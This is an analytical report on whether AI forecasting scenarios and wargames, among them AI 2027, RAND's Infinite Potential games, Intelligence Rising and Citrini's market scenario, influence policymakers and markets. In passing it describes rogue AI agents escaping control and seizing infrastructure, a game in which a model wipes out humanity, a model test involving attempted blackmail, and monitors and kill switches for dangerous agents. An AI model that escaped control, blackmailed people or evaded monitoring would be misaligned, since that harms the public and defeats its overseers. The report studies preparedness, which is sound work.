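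The AI 2027 scenario quickly started a debate. Almost a million people visited its site within weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, by the AI Futures Project. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and appeared on podcasts as different as Lawfare's and Glenn Beck's. Two sceptics agreed to bets, and one reader wrote a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the fastest AI progress until the next decade.

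Like the World Bank's download figures, the visitor count doesn't show whether a reader was a student or a minister. The replies that the authors chose to answer are more informative. Nearly all were about whether the forecast was right rather than what a government should do. For example, one critic calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17%, and another argued that a single bottleneck would hold up automated research.

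The authors hadn't proposed much for a government to do either. In the same post, they wrote that they might start working on policy recommendations and invited people in AI policy to join their tabletop exercise. The British flood researchers had also avoided recommendations, but gave officials cost estimates for a strategy the officials already had to write. An official convinced and alarmed by AI 2027 would have had to work out what to do next alone.

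### What Vance said about it

The most senior reader on record is JD Vance, the US vice president. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on a podcast, and the interview was published in print as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). When Vance appeared on the same podcast soon afterwards, Douthat mentioned that the previous guest had been prophesying AI-driven doom and asked Vance how much he worried about the technology.

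The machine transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* gives the whole exchange. Vance started with jobs and was fairly relaxed about them. He expected AI to make most workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers. Douthat pointed out that this was slow change compared with current predictions. Vance was more worried about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots. He also mentioned a collapse of cybersecurity that would leave bank accounts unsafe, and AI-driven interference with communications in space.

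Then he added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but the previous guest was Kokotajlo, so he almost certainly meant AI 2027.

Douthat next asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

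### Two readings of the interview

The critic SE Gyges thought the AI 2027 scenario had backfired. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the authors wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they "failed completely". In Gyges's view, the thriller plot about an arms race with China crowds out the safety argument, and only readers who already care about AI safety will think safety is the main point.

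Others thought this was unfair to the authors. American officials have treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, so their default answer to a pause is no. A vice president who says "I don't know" has at least treated one as possible, which would be a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

Both readings depend on the scenario having influenced Vance, and there isn't much evidence that it did. He already favoured racing in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario can't have created that belief, but it may have strengthened it, which would be conceptual use in Pelz's terms.

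The more hopeful reading has a similar problem. Douthat raised the pause, and he seems to have raised the arms race in the same question. An official can answer "I don't know" without having read anything. Vance's own list of worries didn't include a company losing control of its AI, which is the central event in the story, and his forecast for jobs was far more gradual than the story's.

SE Gyges does have one good piece of evidence. Vance doubts a pause for almost the same reason that leads to disaster in the race ending, where the people in charge carry on with an AI they distrust because China is close behind. Vance may have noticed this and disagreed, perhaps because he thought the danger from China was more real. But nothing he said suggests that he took the ending as a warning about that argument.

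Vance's later statements don't settle the question. In 2026 he told reporters that President Trump wanted America to win the AI race against all other countries, and that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation (The Dialog's *Magnificent humanity*). That September he complained of "really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres, but attributes his unease to certain uses of AI and to treating it as a person. He had expressed similar worries about chatbots in 2025.

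Vance said he had read the scenario, and he mentioned it after Douthat had alluded to its main author. That puts him at the second stage of the ladder that Landry and colleagues used, or the third if mentioning a work on a podcast counts as citing it. To tell whether he went further, someone would need to know what he thought in March 2025 about losing control of AI, and whether he asked his staff for anything after reading the scenario.

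### Other readers in Washington

At least one other person in the White House was following AI 2027. In 2025, when Kokotajlo changed his forecast to later dates, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry about having been misled. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved the dates earlier again, according to FutureSearch.

Marcus goes much further in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He claims that the United States has built its "entire national policy" around the false idea that AGI is imminent, and that many of the scenario's talking points have resonated in Washington. But he doesn't identify a decision that would have been different without the scenario. Many of those talking points, especially about China, were circulating long before it was published in April 2025. AI companies were also telling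 officials that AGI was close, and Marcus describes AI 2027 as practically marketing material for them.

A House hearing in June 2025 shows how hard it is to separate these influences. It was officially about staying ahead of authoritarian rivals, but several members asked about superintelligence and about AI that does its own research. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the subject with a film clip, which he said was from *The Matrix*, and another member asked about an Anthropic test in which a model attempted blackmail. AI 2027 had come out less than three months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that it prompted the questions.

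According to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the committee in his opening statement that extremely powerful AI might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Members who had never heard of Kokotajlo could therefore have got the same worry, with almost the same date, from Clark.

### Scenarios written for officials

Two other sets of scenarios had a more specific audience. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios about advanced AI for European policymakers. In one, progress levels off, and in another it speeds up sharply. Others focus on rivalry or cooperation between governments. An official can test a policy against these different futures, which is difficult with AI 2027 because both its endings follow the same rapid early progress.

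Nobody appears to have documented a European policy that changed because of the Centre's scenarios. This may only mean that nobody looked, or that officials used the scenarios in meetings that left no public record. A European Commission impact assessment that tested its options against the five scenarios would be good evidence of influence. An invitation to present them in Brussels would be much weaker evidence, just as Dunleavy and colleagues could learn little about the transport department's plans from a warm reception.

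The British government's AI 2030 scenarios were written closer to a decision. The Government Office for Science built them from five uncertainties rather than crossing two. The five include how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is. The office described five futures, including "AI Disappoints", in which AI falls short of expectations. The government published a version in October 2023, in a set of papers on AI risk released just before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

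The UK government made some documented use of the scenarios, including them in its preparation for an event it was hosting. In a speech that week, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak referred to the newly published analysis of AI risks and announced the AI Safety Institute.

Readers of the published papers can't have prompted the Institute, because Sunak announced it in the week the papers came out. The government had also already set up a taskforce on advanced AI earlier in the year. Drafts may have influenced officials who saw them, but the papers also included a discussion of existing AI systems and an assessment of security risks, and either could have mattered more than the five futures. As with Future Flooding, publication and direct contact with officials happened together, and the contact seems more likely to have influenced them.

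### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is more a long series of essays than a scenario, although its later parts describe how the next few years might go. Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to build it before China. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets far better, and he expected the government to eventually run a national AGI project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project.

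Aschenbrenner stated what he wanted, which makes his influence easier to look for than Kokotajlo's. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended his "Situational Awareness" essays in September 2024. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

The match in wording and the five-month gap make a link plausible, but they don't establish one. The Manhattan Project is probably the first comparison most Americans would make for a huge government technology programme. The commission's job is to study competition with China, so it had its own reasons to recommend a race. A commissioner's account of where the idea came from, or an early draft that cited the essays in its notes, would be more convincing. The idea was still being discussed at the June 2025 hearing, where Representative Ritchie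 Torres asked Clark about the "Manhattan project framing". Clark agreed that the work should happen in America, but pointed out that private companies were doing it.

Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essays. Investors are a promising audience for scenarios meant to prompt action, because they can respond quickly by selling shares, without consulting anyone.

### Citrini Research and the market

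On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm founded by James van Geelen, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Substack with Alap Shah. The scenario is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. It includes a warning near the top that it is "a scenario, not a prediction".

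In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too. Citrini describes a company that spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, then cuts staff spending to $70 million and raises AI spending to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. This is why the scenario's recession doesn't slow AI spending.

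Citrini also named companies that would suffer. AI agents shopping on customers' behalf would choose the cheapest delivery regardless of habit, which would hurt DoorDash and Uber. They would also avoid card fees, which would hurt Mastercard and American Express.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04% and software stocks fell 3.82%. Many reports connected the fall with Citrini, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the fall may have been the first AI-related dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But a lot else had happened since Friday that could have contributed.

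| What fell on 23 February | Fall | Another likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.04% | New tariffs announced over the weekend |
| IBM | 13.15% | Anthropic's post that morning about modernising old COBOL software |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| AppLovin | 9.1% | Existing fears about AI competition in software |
| Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard, American Express | 4–6% each | The general fall, and for card companies, existing worries about credit |

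The Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs on Friday. Trump announced a new 10% tariff that day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Before trading opened in New York on Monday, *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* (Edwards, 2026) reported stock falls in Asia and Europe and attributed them to tariffs. Citrini had also published by then, so we can't use the early falls to cleanly separate the two possible causes.

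The Associated Press report that evening, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), attributed the fall to tariffs and to investors selling shares of companies likely to lose out because of AI. It didn't mention Citrini. The selling had been going on for weeks, and the report's figures imply that AppLovin had lost about 38% of its value in 2026 before that Monday.

IBM's shares fell most sharply, but this is poor evidence of Citrini's influence because a competitor's new product announcement is a more ordinary reason to sell than a scenario about 2028. SiliconANGLE (2026) identified Anthropic's post about moving COBOL programs to newer languages as one cause of the day's losses, and many COBOL programs run on IBM's mainframes.

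The best evidence for an effect is the fall in the share prices of the companies Citrini named. *A feedback loop with no brake* reports that Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express each lost between 4% and 6%, several times the fall in the index. Tariffs give investors no obvious reason to single out food delivery. The evidence from the card companies is less clear, because ICE, which runs the New York Stock Exchange, noted that Citrini's unemployment figures hit lenders when investors were already nervous about bad loans to software companies. A fair test would compare every company in the scenario with a similar one that Citrini left out, rather than pick four that fell.

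*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a more formal study of share prices that month, but it can't isolate the scenario's effect either. It measures a three-day window around 24 February, and its main results don't treat 23 February as a separate event because the two windows would overlap. Unusual trading rose almost as much in the comparison companies (0.70 on a logarithmic scale) as in the service vendors most exposed to AI agents (0.73), so something was affecting the market much more broadly.

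Citrini's post probably moved some prices that Monday, mostly those of the companies it named, and probably explains a small part of the fall in the whole market. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman writes only that it "may have played a role". He compares it with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened an audience that was already anxious. If the comparison is right, the same post might have moved prices very little in a calmer month.

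### How economists and officials answered

Economists mostly rejected the scenario, chiefly because of its account of what happens to the savings. In Citrini's example, the company's staff lose $30 million, but AI suppliers gain $15 million and the company keeps the other $15 million. Somebody will spend or invest that money, or customers will get lower prices. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that the scenario requires income from labour to collapse and the owners of capital to spend almost nothing. He also reported that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

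Krugman allowed one exception. If the people who lose from AI are deep in debt, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but Citrini's scenario is similar, with well-paid workers struggling to pay their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. Krugman and Citrini therefore disagree partly about household debt, which analysts can check, as well as about how fast AI improves.

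There was more doubt among finance professors than in the headlines. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* asked a panel whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% of the answers were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, thought Citrini greatly overestimated how fast large organisations could change.

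By Tuesday, Pierre Yared, acting chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had called the scenario "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports a further complaint that the scenario broke basic rules of economic accounting. Citrini had written for investors, and the fall in share prices, whatever caused it, probably did more than the argument to bring the scenario to Yared's attention.

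## Do exercises on advanced AI reach the officials who would decide?

Kokotajlo and Citrini couldn't choose their readers. People who run a tabletop exercise can invite the officials who would have to act and keep them in one room for several hours. That looks much more like embedded foresight than a website does, but an official can attend an exercise without bringing any decision along. Three questions help to establish how embedded it was:

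- Was a decision owner present, with authority over the matter in real life as well as in the game?
- Was a live decision on the table, one that the participants' organisation had to make anyway?
- Did anyone follow up later to find out what the participants had done differently?

The American freight workshops had a decision owner and real investments to choose between, but the researchers didn't report whether spending changed afterwards.

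### A rogue AI in two hours

RAND runs a large series of games on advanced AI, called Infinite Potential. The games use a method called "The Day After", which RAND had applied to nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in the 1990s. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs, between January and June 1995, of an exercise about a crisis involving Iran and a threat to Saudi Arabia. The designers revised the exercise as they went.

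In the AI version, 10 to 16 people usually play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The game lasts two hours and requires no preparation. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

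*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such game. It opens with an expert briefing the players on a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible. Players question the expert, and the facilitator then leads them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. They have to advise the president on a response, which could include military action or shutting down digital systems.

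The expert then briefs the players again. A week has passed in the game, and investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. Players revise their advice and review their earlier recommendations. In some games the facilitator also asks what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

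The new information makes the response harder for anyone who had already blamed China. Players thought that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to prepare for further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They doubted that a government could prepare for conflict with China and seek its help at the same time. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. These steps are similar to robust options, but they suit several possible culprits rather than several possible futures.

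Throughout the game, a notetaker records what the players argue about and which capabilities and plans they wish they had. RAND analysts compare the notes from all the runs and write an after-action report. For Robot Insurgency, they listed seven key issues, seven capabilities and five "playbooks", or plans prepared in advance. The capabilities included backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China for talking about rogue AI.

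The report's next steps are more games, and in some of them RAND may give players a quick way to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much it helps. This would be a good use of the format, because it could show that something players keep asking for makes little difference.

### Serving officials, former officials and analysts

The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 places in total. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The last group was made up of eleven current and former officials, while the one before it had eleven analysts and one official.

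Smith and colleagues count current and former officials together, so we can't tell how many of the 17 could have acted on what they learned. Some certainly held office at the time. Most of these were civil servants, with some political appointees and several military officers. RAND had invited people from the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce.

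The mix of players affects how much weight the findings deserve. Players wanted a back channel to China in every game, including the one without any analysts, so the idea didn't come only from think tanks. Plans for communicating with the public came up in only two games.

RAND looked for officials in agencies that AGI might affect and took recommendations from people it had already invited. It invited some policymakers because they had expressed interest in AI. That is a sensible way to recruit for a game, but officials who think AGI is hype were probably less likely to come, and some of them would take part in decisions during a real crisis.

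Several other reports in the series don't identify any participants as current officials. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* lists former federal officials but no current ones, as does the newsletter Faster, Please! in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, its account of another RAND game. The summary of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* refers to participants "from government", but the methodology mentions only former officials. The 119 participants in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) included senior government officials, but the summary doesn't say how many or distinguish current officials from former ones.

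| Scenario | Games | Serving officials | Former officials | Other players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Some | Some (17 with serving officials) | 33 analysts |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Senior officials, status unclear | Not listed separately | Analysts and subject experts |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | None mentioned | In some games | RAND analysts and outside experts |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | None mentioned | Yes | Law students, academics, RAND researchers |
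| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | None mentioned | Yes | Business and civil-society leaders, AI policy and think tank experts |

Adding up the games across all of RAND's reports would probably count some sessions twice, because another RAND report also covers 26 games and its five scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Business and Civil Society. A RAND report on 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios may overlap with it too.

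Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 games and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. At two hours a game, that makes about 700 places, though some people may have filled several. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of "hundreds" of simulations. These totals measure activity and don't distinguish games played by law students from games played by deputy secretaries.

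### Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe had more success reaching senior people in government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials at each. RAND Europe developed them with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The scenario drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks.

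The officials played members of a Cabinet that had publicly backed and funded the developer of an AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were now using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. If the Cabinet acted against the developer, it would have to admit it had failed to govern the technology properly, and would damage a company it regarded as a strategic asset. It also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of how dangerous the model was, and the developer had reasons to play the danger down.

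In the first turn, the government at least had some influence over the company. The second turn took that away by introducing an equally capable rival model with few safeguards. The rival model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. Restricting FlowGPT would now achieve much less, because the criminals could switch to the rival model.

Officials spent part of the exercise debating what they were facing rather than responding to it. They wanted governments to agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also wanted in-house technical staff to evaluate AI models. Without a review of how exposed critical systems were, they couldn't decide what to protect first, so they wanted that too. They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a broad public warning. International negotiations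 were too slow to help during the crisis. Officials also had to consider whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

One of their ideas was that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from AI developers, which didn't require waiting for a crisis. An official could start by adding a disclosure clause to the next contract with an AI company. If the organisers had built a session around a contract that one of these governments was negotiating, the session would have addressed a pending decision.

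The officials worked on a fictional emergency and played ministers, who would have the final say in a real one. They were probably much closer to such a decision than most of RAND's American players, since a senior official may well write the advice that a minister follows. In their summary, Shamir and colleagues report what the officials wanted but don't mention a later check on what any of the three governments did.

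### Two games about a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is older than RAND's series and has a different purpose. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all competing to build AI powerful enough to transform society. A game has four to twelve players, takes about four hours, and covers two years per round, according to *Intelligence Rising* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

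The main evidence about the game comes from the people who ran it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators, who recalled that players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and that theft of AI models or secrets was one of the most common events. They also recalled that companies in the game stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and that good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

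The facilitators also said that running the games had made them much more worried about a race and about war between the countries involved. Their changes of mind are better documented than those of the participants. A separate evaluation of the participants was still forthcoming when the paper came out.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. As human-level AI came within reach, nobody was spending anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

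According to the article, the researchers behind the game expect very powerful AI within a few years, think it is highly likely to be dangerous, and have built this view into the rules. The players' repeated catastrophes are therefore not independent evidence for that view. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the game, wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That aim is reasonable for a class as well as a Cabinet, and the organisers have run the game for doctoral students in AI and at leading AI laboratories.

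The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has a similar exercise for 8 to 14 people. One plays the US president, another the head of a leading AI company, and another China. Someone may also play the AIs. The facilitator plays "Reality" and rolls dice when the result of a move is uncertain. Most games end with the development of superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war.

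Anyone can request a session by filling in a form, and other groups run the exercise too. An AI safety group in Montréal, for example, used an event page to offer tickets to an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* session that begins in January 2028. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, reports more than 200 participants in total, including experts and policymakers. It is unclear how many were policymakers or what they had the power to decide.

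*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* reports that reviews had been positive and that people found the exercise useful for working out how they think AI will develop. The AI 2027 team hoped that millions would eventually play an online version. Shell's managers also seemed to like the 1972 scenarios, but most didn't act on them.

There is clearer evidence that the players influenced the authors. The AI Futures Project says about 25 exercises informed *AI 2027*. Exercises and discussions with policymakers also informed its *AI 2040*, a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. A policymaker who took part may have helped shape that plan without changing anything in their own department.

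### A government as co-host

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the workshop with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, led two of the discussion groups.

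*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures for 2030 that participants considered. In one, AI stalls at about its current level. In another, it becomes more capable and stays mostly under its users' control, but leaves society vulnerable. The other three involve superintelligence under the control of several rival actors, a single actor, or nobody.

Their main recommendation is that governments start preparing now, including for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also recommend that no one develop either until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The day's scenarios made some of this advice likely, because three of the five involve superintelligence and the organisers chose all five for their ability to illuminate largely neglected risks.

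A government co-host is a good sign, because somebody in the Privy Council Office thought the subject deserved a day of officials' time. But the workshop's stated purpose was to explore the implications of AI, not to settle a budget, a bill or a strategy. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably helped intelligence officials speak freely, but it also makes any later influence harder to trace. The organisers invited participants to comment on a draft of the report, and warned readers that the final version didn't necessarily reflect everyone's views. They still called the findings preliminary when the report came out in 2026.

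American officials appear to have gone further in private. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022, when he was national security adviser, he started a scenario-planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. The participants met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, partly by role-playing the two countries against each other. They worked for the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, whereas RAND's players only take the roles of people who run such organisations. This is the strongest candidate for embedded foresight on AGI, but it is also the hardest to check, because the details are classified and Sullivan didn't disclose how the exercises ended.

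Members of Congress are easier to follow because their bills are public. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that two members, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined experts at a meeting on how the US government could prepare for AGI. The meeting was a discussion rather than a game, and neither member can pass a law alone. But if either introduced a bill based on the meeting, anyone could compare its text with the participants' recommendations.

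| Exercise | Decision owner present? | Live decision? | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's American games | Some serving officials, authority unclear | No, a fictional crisis | None reported; more games planned |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Senior officials, playing ministers | No, a fictional crisis | None mentioned |
| Intelligence Rising | None identified; players include former officials and students | No | Facilitators' memories; participant evaluation planned |
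| AI Futures Project | Some policymakers, authority unknown | No | Positive reviews |
| Ottawa workshop | Security and intelligence officials | None identified | Comments on the draft report |
| White House process | Officials from the departments concerned | Unknown | Classified |

### Why players' requests aren't uptake

RAND's reports include dozens of things that players thought the government should build, write or fund. Some of the players were senior officials, but asking for something in a game doesn't mean they had decided to provide it.

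Players also don't have to live with the consequences of what they propose. The Robot Insurgency players could request backup systems for food, finance and health care without saying which budget would pay for them. In the Cyber Surprise game, China uses AI to repair its computer networks so quickly that American spies start losing access. Many players argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system while they still could, despite the possibility of retaliation. They might be more careful in office, where the retaliation would be real.

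The scenario also suggests many of the answers. People who have just spent an hour unable to identify an attacker will want better ways to do it. When four groups in a row make the same request, that shows the scenario reliably produces it. This is useful to know, but a budget official would still have to compare the request with needs the scenario left out.

What a player says then goes through several steps before publication. RAND's notetakers record both the needs that players state and those that the discussion only implies. For the 26 games on economic and social effects, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the findings, and people then reviewed the results. This is a practical way to handle so many notes, but a reader can't always tell whether a player stated a need or an analyst inferred it.

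Players may also have formed their recommendations before the game. In RAND's Two Moonshots game, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who were more concerned about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. This clearly explains why officials disagree, but without a record of what each player thought beforehand, nobody can say whether the game changed any minds.

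Showing uptake would require evidence from after the game. For the back channel to China, that evidence might be a dated record that the State Department had proposed talks about rogue AI, that someone who had played Robot Insurgency pushed for them, and that the department had no such plan before the game. If an official who already wanted the talks cited RAND's report to win over colleagues, that would be symbolic use. It would still matter, but the game wouldn't have been the source of the idea.

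### The case for preparedness

The designers could reply that being tied to a live decision is the wrong test for a game. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues expect US government policy on AGI to develop through crises and specific incidents, rather than mainly in advance, because the effects could be so large and are so hard to predict. If they are right, a game can't be tied to a live decision, because the decision won't exist until the crisis does.

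This is a fair argument, and it explains several features of the games that otherwise look like weaknesses. A busy official can find time for a two-hour session that needs no preparation. Running the same scenario with different groups brings out more problems than one group would notice. Former officials know how a crisis meeting works, and some will advise their successors or return to government. Someone who has already had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help might recognise the dilemma sooner next time, though none of these benefits would show up as a changed decision within a month.

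Some parts of preparedness can be checked before a crisis, such as whether a government has an agreed threshold for a national AI emergency, backup communications, and a plan for shutting down infected robots. An exercise can identify gaps that nobody then fills, as happened with most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Only the participants gain the experience of playing, so a session with eleven analysts and one official mainly prepares analysts.

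RAND has suggested that players in future exercises could criticise playbooks written in advance, to help improve them. That would be closer to real preparation, especially if the agency that would use a playbook drafted it and the players included the staff who would have to carry it out.

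## How do AI companies and the US defence department use AI scenarios internally?

RAND's published reports on its games describe what the players faced and what they asked for. AI companies publish almost no such reports on their own exercises, although their executives can delay a model or change a budget. A law signed in December 2025 requires some of the US defence department's most senior officials to study advanced AI and publish part of their findings, but their report isn't due until the end of January 2027.

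### Rehearsing the aftermath

In October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the story. The executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. It might start when a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests or someone finds an unexpected way to misuse an available model. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

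OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson said its teams hold "preparedness exercises" in which they work through a range of scenarios, and that the company doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson didn't mention Congress, a backlash or top executives, so these may be different exercises from the ones Axios heard about. Anthropic declined to comment.

Other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on Axios, so they add little independent evidence. They also changed it slightly. Axios wrote that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, while NDTV wrote in *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* that some of them consider it a serious possibility.

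If Axios is right about who took part, the players in these exercises hold real power over AI, unlike the players in most of RAND's games. It isn't public whether they had a real decision to make at the time, or whether anyone later checked what they had done differently.

### Planning for the next law

A company might use such an exercise to practise containing an incident, decide in advance when it would hold back a model, or prepare for the politics that follow. Axios gives the most detail on the political planning, which focuses mainly on educating members of Congress quickly. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws and policies that American leaders will turn to after a disaster.

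This is a shrewd use of foresight, because a bill that a company had drafted and ready the week after a catastrophe would be as well timed as the British flood study. But Congress would decide whether to pass it, and Axios doesn't report that any members of Congress took part.

The planners expect Democrats to move fast after the midterm elections to shut AI down, and then to run into trouble because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on building data centres, and people can already download open-weight models that could cause harm. These assumptions may be true, but they suit the companies, which would make roughly the same case against a shutdown. It would help to know whether anyone in the exercises had to argue the other side. One Democratic aide told Axios that the parties had cooperated during Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, which is a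 reason to doubt the prediction of gridlock.

No public document shows that these scenarios changed what a company asked Congress for. Companies rarely explain how they arrive at a lobbying position, so the scenarios may have had an influence that was not made public.

### From a danger to a set action

Operational planning is easier to follow because it can end in a rule that staff have to obey. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes such a rule at OpenAI. When the company's monitoring system flags an agent that appears to be doing something dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This default matters because an engineer who can't decide has to stop the agent. After Exercise Cygnus, by contrast, nothing happened automatically when officials missed a deadline. Anthropic has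 concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

OpenAI's rule is the kind of result scenario planners hope for, but it may have come more from experience than from imagined scenarios. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That is a useful check against a real incident, but it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had rehearsed such a breach beforehand.

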